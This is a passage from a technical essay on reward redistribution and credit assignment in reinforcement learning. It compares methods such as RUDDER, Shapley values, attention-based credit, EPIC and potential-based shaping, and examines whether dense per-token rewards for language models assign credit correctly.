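| *RUDDER*, coin-flipping policy | 5, 0, 5 | 5, 0, −5 |
| Advantage, coin-flipping policy | 2.5, 0, 5 | 2.5, 0, −5 |
| Shapley, wrong choice when absent | 5, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
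| Equal shares | 3.33, 3.33, 3.33 | 0, 0, 0 |

*RUDDER* and the advantage assign taking the key the same reward in both runs, as any reward that depends only on the state and action must. The Shapley value and equal shares divide the total reward of a finished run, so they assign taking the key 5 and 3.33, respectively, if the agent later opens the door, and 0 if it doesn't. No potential function over states can produce this difference, so these splits are not potential-based shaping.

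The same applies to attention-based credit, the method in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024). Reward models are usually transformers, networks in which each position combines information from other positions using weights called attention. The method takes the weights that the last layer uses to compute the final score, averages them over the layer's parallel attention heads, and gives each token of the response the corresponding share of the score. If the weights on the successful run were 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, its rewards would be (6, 1, 3).

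Chan and colleagues argue that spreading the final score over tokens by attention is potential-based shaping and therefore safe. Their potential for a prefix is the final score times the attention its tokens have received. Both depend on text that comes after the prefix, so when the model samples its continuations, the same prefix can have a different potential for every ending. The potential would be well defined if the model always continued a prefix in the same way. At the end of the response, the potential also equals the whole score instead of zero. In the simplest version of the method, this doubles the score relative to the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Chan and colleagues fix this doubling by mixing the old and new rewards in a way that keeps the total the same.

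Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that any redistribution that preserves the total reward of every run also preserves every policy's expected return, even if the redistributed rewards depend on how the run ends. The best policy therefore stays the same. The same reasoning applies to the similar theorem that Cao and colleagues state for their Shapley rewards.

The theorem holds for total returns, but PPO judges an action only by the rewards that follow it. This is harmless under shaping, since nothing the agent does at the door can change the reward it has already received for the key. It may not be harmless when the split depends on how the run ends. Suppose the agent can also sell the key at the door for 6. A split might give (9, 0, 1) to the run that opens the door and (3, 0, 3) to the run that sells the key. The totals are still 10 and 6, but at the door, opening earns 1 and selling earns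 3, so an agent that looks only at later rewards learns to sell.

### What the reward model computes on the way

Attention weights have a more basic weakness as a measure of credit. Cao and colleagues object that they are never negative, so every token in a response gets the same sign as the response's score. They add that people dispute whether attention explains a model's output at all, and that much of the relevant processing happens in earlier layers. The undetermined constant is also a bigger problem for attention weights than for Shapley values. If a response scores −2, a token with half the attention gets −1, the lowest reward in the response. If every response's score rises by 6, this response scores 4 and the same token gets 2, the highest reward. The two reward models fit the comparisons equally well but rank the tokens in opposite orders.

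*RED* (2024), as Hu and colleagues describe it, instead rewards each step with the difference between the scores of successive prefixes. This reward depends only on the text so far, so it avoids the problem with endings. It also really is shaping, with the prefix scores as the potential. If the reward model scores the key-and-door run as x after taking the key, y after the corridor and 10 at the end, the rewards are (x, y − x, 10 − y).

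The rewards are differences between prefix scores, so their meaning depends on what those scores measure. The classical reward model learns from comparisons of complete responses, which don't constrain its scores for unfinished ones. Prefix scores of −20 and 10 would fit the data as well as any others, and would give rewards of (−20, 30, 0). A real network probably won't produce scores this extreme, because it processes a long prefix much as it processes a complete response. But it may score a prefix that stops mid-sentence as a bad answer, and then the words that complete the sentence get a large reward for completing it. If researchers instead train the prefix scores to predict the final result under a stated policy, the differences have a clear meaning as estimates of that policy's advantages.

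Other methods learn the allocation or derive it from gradients. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first divides the score among sentences. It replaces each sentence with several variants, records how the score and the sentence's numerical representation change, and fits an influence vector that relates the two changes. A rule from bargaining theory turns these vectors into shares, and a small network divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

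When the influence vectors of different sentences are at right angles, the bargaining rule gives each sentence a share proportional to the length of its vector, so lengths of 3 and 1 give shares of 75% and 25%. Because a length has no sign, the share measures how sensitive the score is to a sentence, and a sentence that hurts the response can get as large a positive reward as one that helps it. The paper calls the direct derivation of token rewards from a single score "ill-posed" and doesn't present its result as the true credit. It aims for stable training and says that other mechanisms with similar properties could replace the bargaining rule.

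Hu and colleagues define credit by its effect on training. They use the reward model's gradient to estimate how much the score would rise if the language model made each token slightly more likely. Tokens with a larger estimated gain get a larger weight, and the weights average 1, so the response as a whole keeps its original influence. This definition is clear, but it covers only the next update. If the language model was already certain to write a token, making it more likely changes almost nothing, so the estimated gain is close to zero however important the token was. DPO's implicit reward has the same limitation.

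### The simplest equivalent reward

Some rules are meant for inspecting or comparing rewards, not for training. Jenner and Gleave search all shaped versions of a reward for the one easiest to read. They try two definitions of simplicity, sparsity (a low average size, so most steps are near zero) and smoothness (little change from one step to the next). They recommend showing people the results of several definitions, since a reward can be easy to understand in more than one way.

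If every possible transition in the key-and-door example counts equally, the sparsest version is the original one, whose only non-zero reward is the 10 for opening the door. Moving that reward to the key would require a −10 for walking away from the door, so two transitions would have non-zero rewards. The rule therefore keeps the 10 at the door because this version has the fewest non-zero rewards, regardless of how much the key matters.

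Which version is simplest also depends on which transitions are measured. In continuous tasks, Jenner and Gleave measure simplicity only on the expert runs they plot. If those were all successful key-and-door runs, the sparsest version would be (0, 0, 0), produced by a potential of 10 everywhere before the end. If the potential at the start had to be zero, a single nonzero reward at the key, the corridor or the door would be equally sparse. With a discount of 0.9, the version with the reward at the key would be chosen, because the equivalent reward there is 8.1 instead of 10.

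They tested the approach on both hand-shaped and learned rewards. In a 10-by-10 grid world with a reward of 1 at the goal, they added shaping based on the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, or random potentials. The search recovered a reward close to the original each time, even when the shaped version was unreadable. It also worked for a reward that favoured a particular path to the goal.

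The learned rewards did not become as clear. In the grid worlds, a reward model trained on simulated preferences still looked very noisy after the search, although the goal was somewhat easier to see. A model learned from demonstrations was even further from the true reward. In mountain car, a task in which an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill, the search made the learned rewards much simpler but left some noise. When Jenner and Gleave applied the same search to shaped versions of the true mountain-car reward, it removed all the noise. They conclude that the noise left in the learned rewards probably reflects real errors.

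This last result is the best argument for such rules. If the search works well, whatever it can't remove is not shaping, so the remaining noise is evidence about the reward model. The position of a spike, however, may only reflect how simplicity is defined.

### One representative for each family

A search can get stuck or find ties, so other rules use a formula to pick exactly one reward from each family of shaped versions. Jenner and colleagues continue their analogy with physics and choose the reward with zero divergence. Divergence measures how much more flows out of a point than into it. Without a discount, zero divergence means that the rewards on all transitions out of a state must have the same sum as the rewards on all transitions into it. Applying this rule to every state in the key-and-door example that has a next step gives (1, 1, 5.5) on the successful run. This version also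 has the smallest sum of squared rewards over all transitions.

The corridor step gets as much reward as the key step because the rule makes reward flow evenly through the graph. The numbers also change with details irrelevant to the task. If there were two ways of walking away from the door with the key instead of one, the run's rewards would be (0.69, 0.69, 6.90).

Jenner and colleagues mention a use for such representatives, which is to measure the distance between two reward functions while ignoring shaping. EPIC, a distance that Gleave and others introduced in 2021, first converts each reward to a canonical form:

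C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently from fixed distributions. In effect, the potential of a state is the average immediate reward there. If R contains a shaping term, the averages contain the same term with the opposite sign, and the two cancel. EPIC then compares the canonical forms by their correlation, which also removes differences of scale. Because EPIC draws the states independently, the formula also uses the rewards of impossible transitions, which no data constrain.

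STARC, a family of distances that Skalse and others proposed in 2023, allows several canonical forms. One is the advantage under a stated policy, which removes both shaping and S′-redistribution. The next table applies these rules to the successful run before any rescaling. For EPIC, all six states, including the end state, are equally likely, and so are the actions in each state.

| Rule | Take the key | Walk the corridor | Open the door |
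|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsest, over all transitions | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Zero divergence | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| EPIC's canonical form | −0.83 | 4.17 | 4.17 |
| STARC, advantage of the coin-flipping policy | 2.5 | 0 | 5 |

EPIC's form gives the corridor as much reward as the door, because the corridor leads to the door and the door has a high average immediate reward. It also makes taking the key look slightly harmful. These results would be a serious fault in a measure of credit, but they are not a fault in EPIC, which is meant to compare rewards.

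### Is a convention enough?

The argument for all these rules, as for DPO's log-ratio, is that a stated convention makes results reproducible. If two laboratories convert their learned rewards with the same formula and the same distributions, they get the same numbers whenever the rewards differ only by shaping. If the numbers differ, shaping alone can't explain the difference between the rewards. Researchers can use this to check whether a reward model has changed after retraining, or whether two models trained on the same comparisons have learned the same thing.

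But a rule makes the per-timestep rewards unique by deciding in advance where the undetermined part of the reward goes. If the laboratories agree that the corridor gets 4.17, this shows that they have equivalent rewards and use the same formula, not that the corridor mattered. The comparison with sea level fails here because a different sea level changes every height by the same amount and leaves the highest mountain the highest, whereas a different rule for choosing the potential can change which timestep gets the highest reward.

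But some conventions are less arbitrary than others. *RUDDER*'s 5 for taking the key is the average return of a coin-flipping agent that has taken it, and we can check this by running that agent from the corridor many times. The Shapley value's 5 summarises what happens when the agent makes the wrong choices, which we can also test. No such experiment could confirm or refute the 4.17 for walking down the corridor, because the agent can't act differently there, and the number never described what would happen if it did.

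## If a dense reward trains a better policy, was its credit right?

Researchers who propose a new way to split the reward usually train an agent on it and report how well the agent does. If the agent does better than one trained on the final outcome alone, that doesn't establish that the credit was right, or even closer to right. That inference assumes that a reward crediting the wrong steps would teach the wrong behaviour, because an agent repeats whatever earns reward.

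A dense reward that trains a better policy doesn't necessarily assign credit correctly. Even in the key-and-door example, a reward that puts all the credit on the corridor can train an agent faster than the original reward.

### Faster learning from the wrong step

Suppose the agent uses Q-learning, which keeps a table (a Q-table) with an estimated value for every action in every state. After each step, the agent moves the entry for its action towards the sum of the reward it received and the highest entry for the next state. To keep the numbers simple, every entry starts at 0 and each update moves the entry all the way to that sum. The table below shows the entry for taking the key after one, two and three successful runs.

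| Rewards on the successful run | After 1 run | After 2 runs | After 3 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 10) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| (0, 10, 0) | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| (10, 0, 0) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| (−20, 30, 0) | −20 | 10 | 10 |

Under the original reward, the first run changes only the entry for opening the door, and each later run carries the 10 back one step. Under (0, 10, 0), the reward arrives one step closer to the first choice, so the agent learns to take the key one run sooner. The second reward would therefore do better in a training comparison, even though it credits the corridor, where the agent had no choice.

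In the last version, after the first run, the entry for taking the key is −20 and the entry for ignoring it is 0, so an agent that always picks the highest entry never takes the key again. It would have to explore to discover its mistake. The same behaviour is best under all four rewards, but they differ in how quickly an agent finds it and in whether this particular agent finds it at all.

### Shaping as a different starting point

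Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains these differences. One Q-learning agent receives shaped rewards and starts with the table Q₀(s, a). A second receives the original rewards and starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, every update changes the two tables by the same amount.

To see why, suppose the two tables have changed equally so far, and write D(s, a) for that change. After a step from s to s′ with original reward r, the first agent's update is proportional to

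r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max[Q₀(s′, a′) + D(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − D(s, a)

and the second agent's update is proportional to

r + γ max[Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + D(s′, a′)] − [Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s)] − D(s, a)

The maximum is over the actions a′ in the next state. Φ(s′) is the same for all of them, so we can move it outside the maximum, which makes the two expressions equal. D starts at zero in both tables, so the changes stay equal.

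The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so an agent that chooses by comparing entries within a state behaves the same with either table. This holds whether the agent always takes the action with the highest entry, occasionally picks at random, or picks actions with higher entries with higher probability.

In the example, an agent that receives (0, 10, 0) and starts with all entries at zero learns exactly like one that receives the original rewards and starts with entries of 10 for both actions at the door with the key. The corridor reward has the same effect as an optimistic first guess about the door. It helps because that guess is good for opening the door, and it would help just as much if nothing in the corridor ever mattered.

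A badly chosen potential can also slow learning a great deal without changing the best policy, because it acts as a first guess at the values. Wiewiora warns that when an agent has to find a goal, starting values below the true ones can make the search take time exponential in the number of states and actions. With optimistic starting values and no randomness, the search takes only polynomial time.

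Even a perfect potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used the optimal values as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid, and learning speed still depended on the agent's initial Q-values. According to *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025), earlier work also found that when agents explore by occasionally acting at random, their learning speed depends on how optimistic their initial values are compared with the potential.

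The exact equivalence holds for tables, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. A neural network generalises between states, so we can't always copy the effect of a potential by changing the network's starting values. But training speed still depends on the potential. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) sped up training across 40 Atari games by setting the potential to the agent's own current value estimate times a constant η. An η of about 2 worked best overall, although their convergence proof covers only values below (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.005 for a discount of 0.99. They chose η by its effect on training. Each value of η gives different per-step rewards, and faster training is not evidence that one set of rewards better shows which moves mattered.

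Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, searched for a potential that makes training fast. They worked with rewards learned from demonstrations, which determine the reward only up to shaping. When nothing is random, the optimal value function is in theory an ideal potential, because each step's reward is then its optimal advantage and the agent needs to look only one step ahead. Using a strong policy's learned value function as the potential helped, but a potential tuned for training speed by evolutionary search did clearly better. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the strong policy's value function is accurate only in the states that policy visits, while a new learner spends its early training in other states. If so, the best potential for training depends on which states the learner handles poorly.

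### When the split changes the update

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly. For every action in a run, the algorithm computes ∇log π(a|s), the direction in which to change the model's parameters to make that action more likely. It multiplies each gradient by a weight and sums the results. A positive weight makes the action more likely, and a negative weight makes it less likely.

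Suppose the weight is the return from that action onwards. Shaping changes this return by −Φ(s), whatever the agent does next. The average effect on the update in state s is

E[−Φ(s) ∇log π(a|s)] = −Φ(s) Σ π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s) = −Φ(s) ∇Σ π(a|s) = 0

The second step uses π∇log π = ∇π, and the last follows because the probabilities always sum to 1. So the potential doesn't change the average update, though it can make individual updates more or less noisy.

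Now suppose the weight is only the action's own reward. Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to it. The −Φ(s) averages out as before, but the next state depends on the action, which leaves

E[γΦ(s′) ∇log π(a|s)] = γ Σ ∇π(a|s) E[Φ(s′) | s, a]

This is generally not zero. It pushes the policy towards states with a high potential, even if nothing good follows from them.

For the first choice in the key-and-door example, let the probability of taking the key be p = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), where x is a single parameter. The average update to x is then p(1 − p) times the difference between the average weights for taking and ignoring the key. For the coin-flipping policy, p = ½, so p(1 − p) is ¼.

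| Rewards on the successful run | Update if the weight is the future return | Update if the weight is the action's own reward |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 10) | 1.25 | 0 |
| (0, 10, 0) | 1.25 | 0 |
| (10, 0, 0) | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| (−20, 30, 0) | 1.25 | −5 |

When each action is credited with its future return, the agent learns to take the key equally fast on average in all four versions. When each action is credited only with its own reward, the agent learns nothing about the key in the first two versions, and in the last it learns to leave the key behind.

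Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, give an even smaller example. An answer has two tokens, and the potential is 0 before the first, 1 between them and 0 at the end, so the tokens get rewards of 1 and −1, which sum to 0. If each token is weighted by this total, the model doesn't change. If each token is weighted by its own reward, the update is s₁ − s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the gradients for the two tokens. Weighting the answer as a whole can only produce multiples of s₁ + s₂. Per-token rewards can therefore still change the model even when they telescope to zero.

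Weighting each action by its own reward is correct when the reward is shaped with one particular potential, the value function of the policy in training. Each weight is then a temporal-difference error, which averages to the advantage. So when an algorithm uses per-token rewards as weights, the result depends on how the reward was split across tokens, and a training gain is at least some evidence about the split.

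### A test with matched compute

Singh and colleagues used 1,668 training runs on six small Qwen and Llama models to test how good this evidence is. They wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons before each study. The baseline was GRPO, which gives every token of an answer the same weight. To compute their main dense reward, they cut each solution to a mathematics problem into six segments and sampled continuations from each cut. A segment's credit is the change in the continuations' success rate from its start to its end, which estimates its advantage under the current policy.

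They first checked whether this credit pushes the model in a useful direction. They compared the update it produces with a separate estimate of the direction that raises accuracy, looking only at the part that GRPO could not produce by reweighting whole answers. The cosine between the two averaged 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. It was −0.01 for both an implicit reward (the log-ratio between the current model and its starting version) and the sampled credits shuffled among the segments of each answer.

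This favours the sampled credit, but the reference direction was also estimated by sampling continuations from points partway through the solutions. The result for the implicit reward doesn't carry over directly to DPO, because the model had learned from right and wrong answers, not from preferences.

The training results depended on what the comparison held equal. On Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, sampling four continuations per cut, the difference in accuracy from GRPO was:

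| Held equal | Sampled credit minus GRPO |
|---|---|
| Number of updates | +1.5 points |
| Training time on the graphics processors | −7.8 points |
| Number of generated tokens | −14.3 points |

The continuations used 91% of all generated tokens, so with the same number of tokens, GRPO made 584 updates while training with the sampled credit made only 50. All three comparisons computed credit the same way. If training results determined whether credit was right, the same credit would be right when the methods are compared per update and wrong when they are compared per token.

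Versions that used less compute trailed by less. With one continuation per cut, the deficit was 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 at equal time. In a further study, none of four dense-reward variants beat GRPO with equal training time. These results are good reasons not to use the method with this budget, but they aren't evidence that its credit was wrong.

Another study used a higher learning rate, held the number of updates equal, and varied the weight given to the credit in training. The sampled credit scored within 3 points of GRPO at a low weight but 12.4 points below it at a high weight. Across checkpoints from the high-weight runs, accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, while the cosine with the reference direction stayed at 0.969 or above. The answers stayed about the same length, but the model's choices became more random and it moved much further from its starting point. Singh and colleagues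 think the model may have over-optimised the reward.

At a weight of 4, over the same five random seeds, training with the sampled credit lowered accuracy by 5.2 points, while training with the shuffled credit raised it by 2.2. If training results alone were the test, the shuffled credit would be the better measure of which steps mattered. Shuffled values probably push the policy in no consistent direction and mostly cancel, so even a large weight does little damage.

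Individual segments' credits were also very noisy. With four continuations per cut, the standard error of a credit can reach about 0.35, and with one, the credit can only be −1, 0 or 1. Yet the versions with one, two and four continuations scored about equally on Singh and colleagues' measure of how much one update should help. An update averages over hundreds of segments, which removes much of the noise, but this doesn't make any single segment's credit more accurate.

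### Reported gains from token credit

Other papers from 2026 report clear gains from token-level credit. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on tasks that included household tasks in the text-based simulator ALFWorld. After each run, the model rescores its own tokens with written advice about the task added to its prompt. Tokens that are then more probable than average get extra weight.

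*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with several rewards at once, such as one for the format of a database query and one for its result. For each reward, the model processes its response with and without the information that the reward's checker uses. Tokens whose predictions change most get more of that reward's weight.

The table compares these two methods and two from earlier sections with their baselines. GDPO is a version of GRPO for several rewards.

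| Method | Test | With token credit | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 50.6% | 40.8% (DPO) |
| Manvi and colleagues | AIME 2025, accuracy | 29.3% | 19.0% (GRPO) |
| Zhang and colleagues | ALFWorld, success rate | 94.5% | 75.0% (GRPO) |
| Zhai and colleagues | Database queries, accuracy | 73.2% | 71.6% (GDPO) |

The smallest gain in the table comes with the best evidence that the placement of credit mattered. When Zhai and colleagues shuffled the token weights within each response, keeping their sizes but changing their positions, accuracy fell to 71.0%, slightly below the baseline. Calculating one shared set of weights for all the rewards gave 72.6%. So the original positions were better than random ones on average, and giving each reward its own weights helped. The control doesn't show that any particular highlighted token mattered.

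The gain that Manvi and colleagues report is also evidence about credit, because it depended on the critic's step-by-step values. But the comparison with GRPO is uneven, since both methods trained the policy on 1,024 new solutions, while the critic had already learned from a large collection with 32 solutions per problem. This affects whether the method is worth the extra data more than whether its credit is right.

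Zhang and colleagues' gain is large, and the best of their other baselines reached only 84.4%. But their credit is hard to interpret as a measure of each token's importance. A token scores high if the advised model finds it probable, so a predictable punctuation mark can outrank the name of the object the agent needs. Zhang and colleagues recognise that high confidence may only reflect familiar wording, so they scale the scores by how strongly confidence is associated with success across comparable runs. This scaling is the same for every token in a step, so it doesn't change the tokens' ranking. The token rewards in each step also add up to zero, as in the two-token example, and affect training only because the algorithm uses them as separate weights. Zhang and colleagues note that guaranteeing the same best policy would require a fixed potential.

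The paper measures how the advice changed the model's predictions in four successful runs. By step 150, the log-probability had changed by −0.86 for action words, 0.46 for object names and 0.01 for other tokens. The paper takes this as a sign that training concentrates on the words that matter. But the negative change means the advice made the actions in these successful runs less probable. The comparison also uses a different quantity from the token scores in training.

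Zhao and colleagues ignore the sign of the implicit reward, so a token that hurts a response can get as much credit as one that helps it. The small network that sets their token weights is trained on the same preference loss as the language model, so it learns weights that help fit the preferences. Their results also depend on the test. With the training data behind the 50.6% in the table, the score on MT-Bench, which rates answers to multi-turn questions, fell from 8.2 to 6.9. With preference labels from another model, the win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 30.4% to 42.6%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 8.0 to 7.4.

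Small gains can also come from a change in the size of the updates. In another part of their study, Singh and colleagues raised GRPO's accuracy on one model by 1.9 points just by doubling the learning rate. New token weights can also change the update size, so a gain of a point or two over a baseline run at only one learning rate may have nothing to do with credit. Ruling this out requires a shuffled control and a retuned baseline, and even then the result is an average over all the tokens in training.

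### Replacing a step and resampling

We can test whether a step mattered by returning to the state before it, changing the action and comparing the average returns. In the key-and-door example, if the agent ignores the key and then follows the coin-flipping policy, its average return is 0, compared with 5 if it takes the key. At the door, changing the action lowers the average from 10 to 0. In the corridor, the agent has no other action to take. The reward (0, 10, 0) fails this test because it gives all the credit to the corridor step, although it trained the Q-learning agent faster than the original reward did.

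For a language model, we would stop just before the step, have the model write other versions of it, and continue each version to the end. We would also sample new continuations from the original step. The difference between the two success rates estimates the step's advantage, with the model itself as the comparison policy. As with the second key, this difference will be small if the model would make up for a missing step later.

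If we test only steps with high credit, we can't find important steps that the reward missed, so the sample should also include steps with low credit. We also need new continuations, because reusing the ones that the credit was computed from makes it appear to agree with the reference more than it does. In Singh and colleagues' gradient test, the average cosine was 0.96 when the credit and the reference shared samples, and 0.84 when they didn't.

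Such a test is practical for a small audit. With 200 continuations for the original step and 200 for its replacements, the standard error of the difference is at most 0.05. Testing 50 steps this way would take 20,000 continuations. One training run with the four-continuation reward used about 64,000, since each of its 50 updates sampled four continuations from each of five cuts in each of 64 solutions.

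Sometimes we know in advance where the credit should go. Zhai and colleagues used instructions such as "end with this phrase", for which the checker reads only one part of the response. When the model had followed the instruction, that part contained about a tenth of the tokens but received about 30% of the relevance score. For a required final phrase, it contained 4% of the tokens and received about 40% of the score. These shares are higher than chance would give, but most of the relevance still falls on text that the checker never reads. Some of that text may have helped the model to follow the instruction, and only replacing it and resampling would show whether it did.
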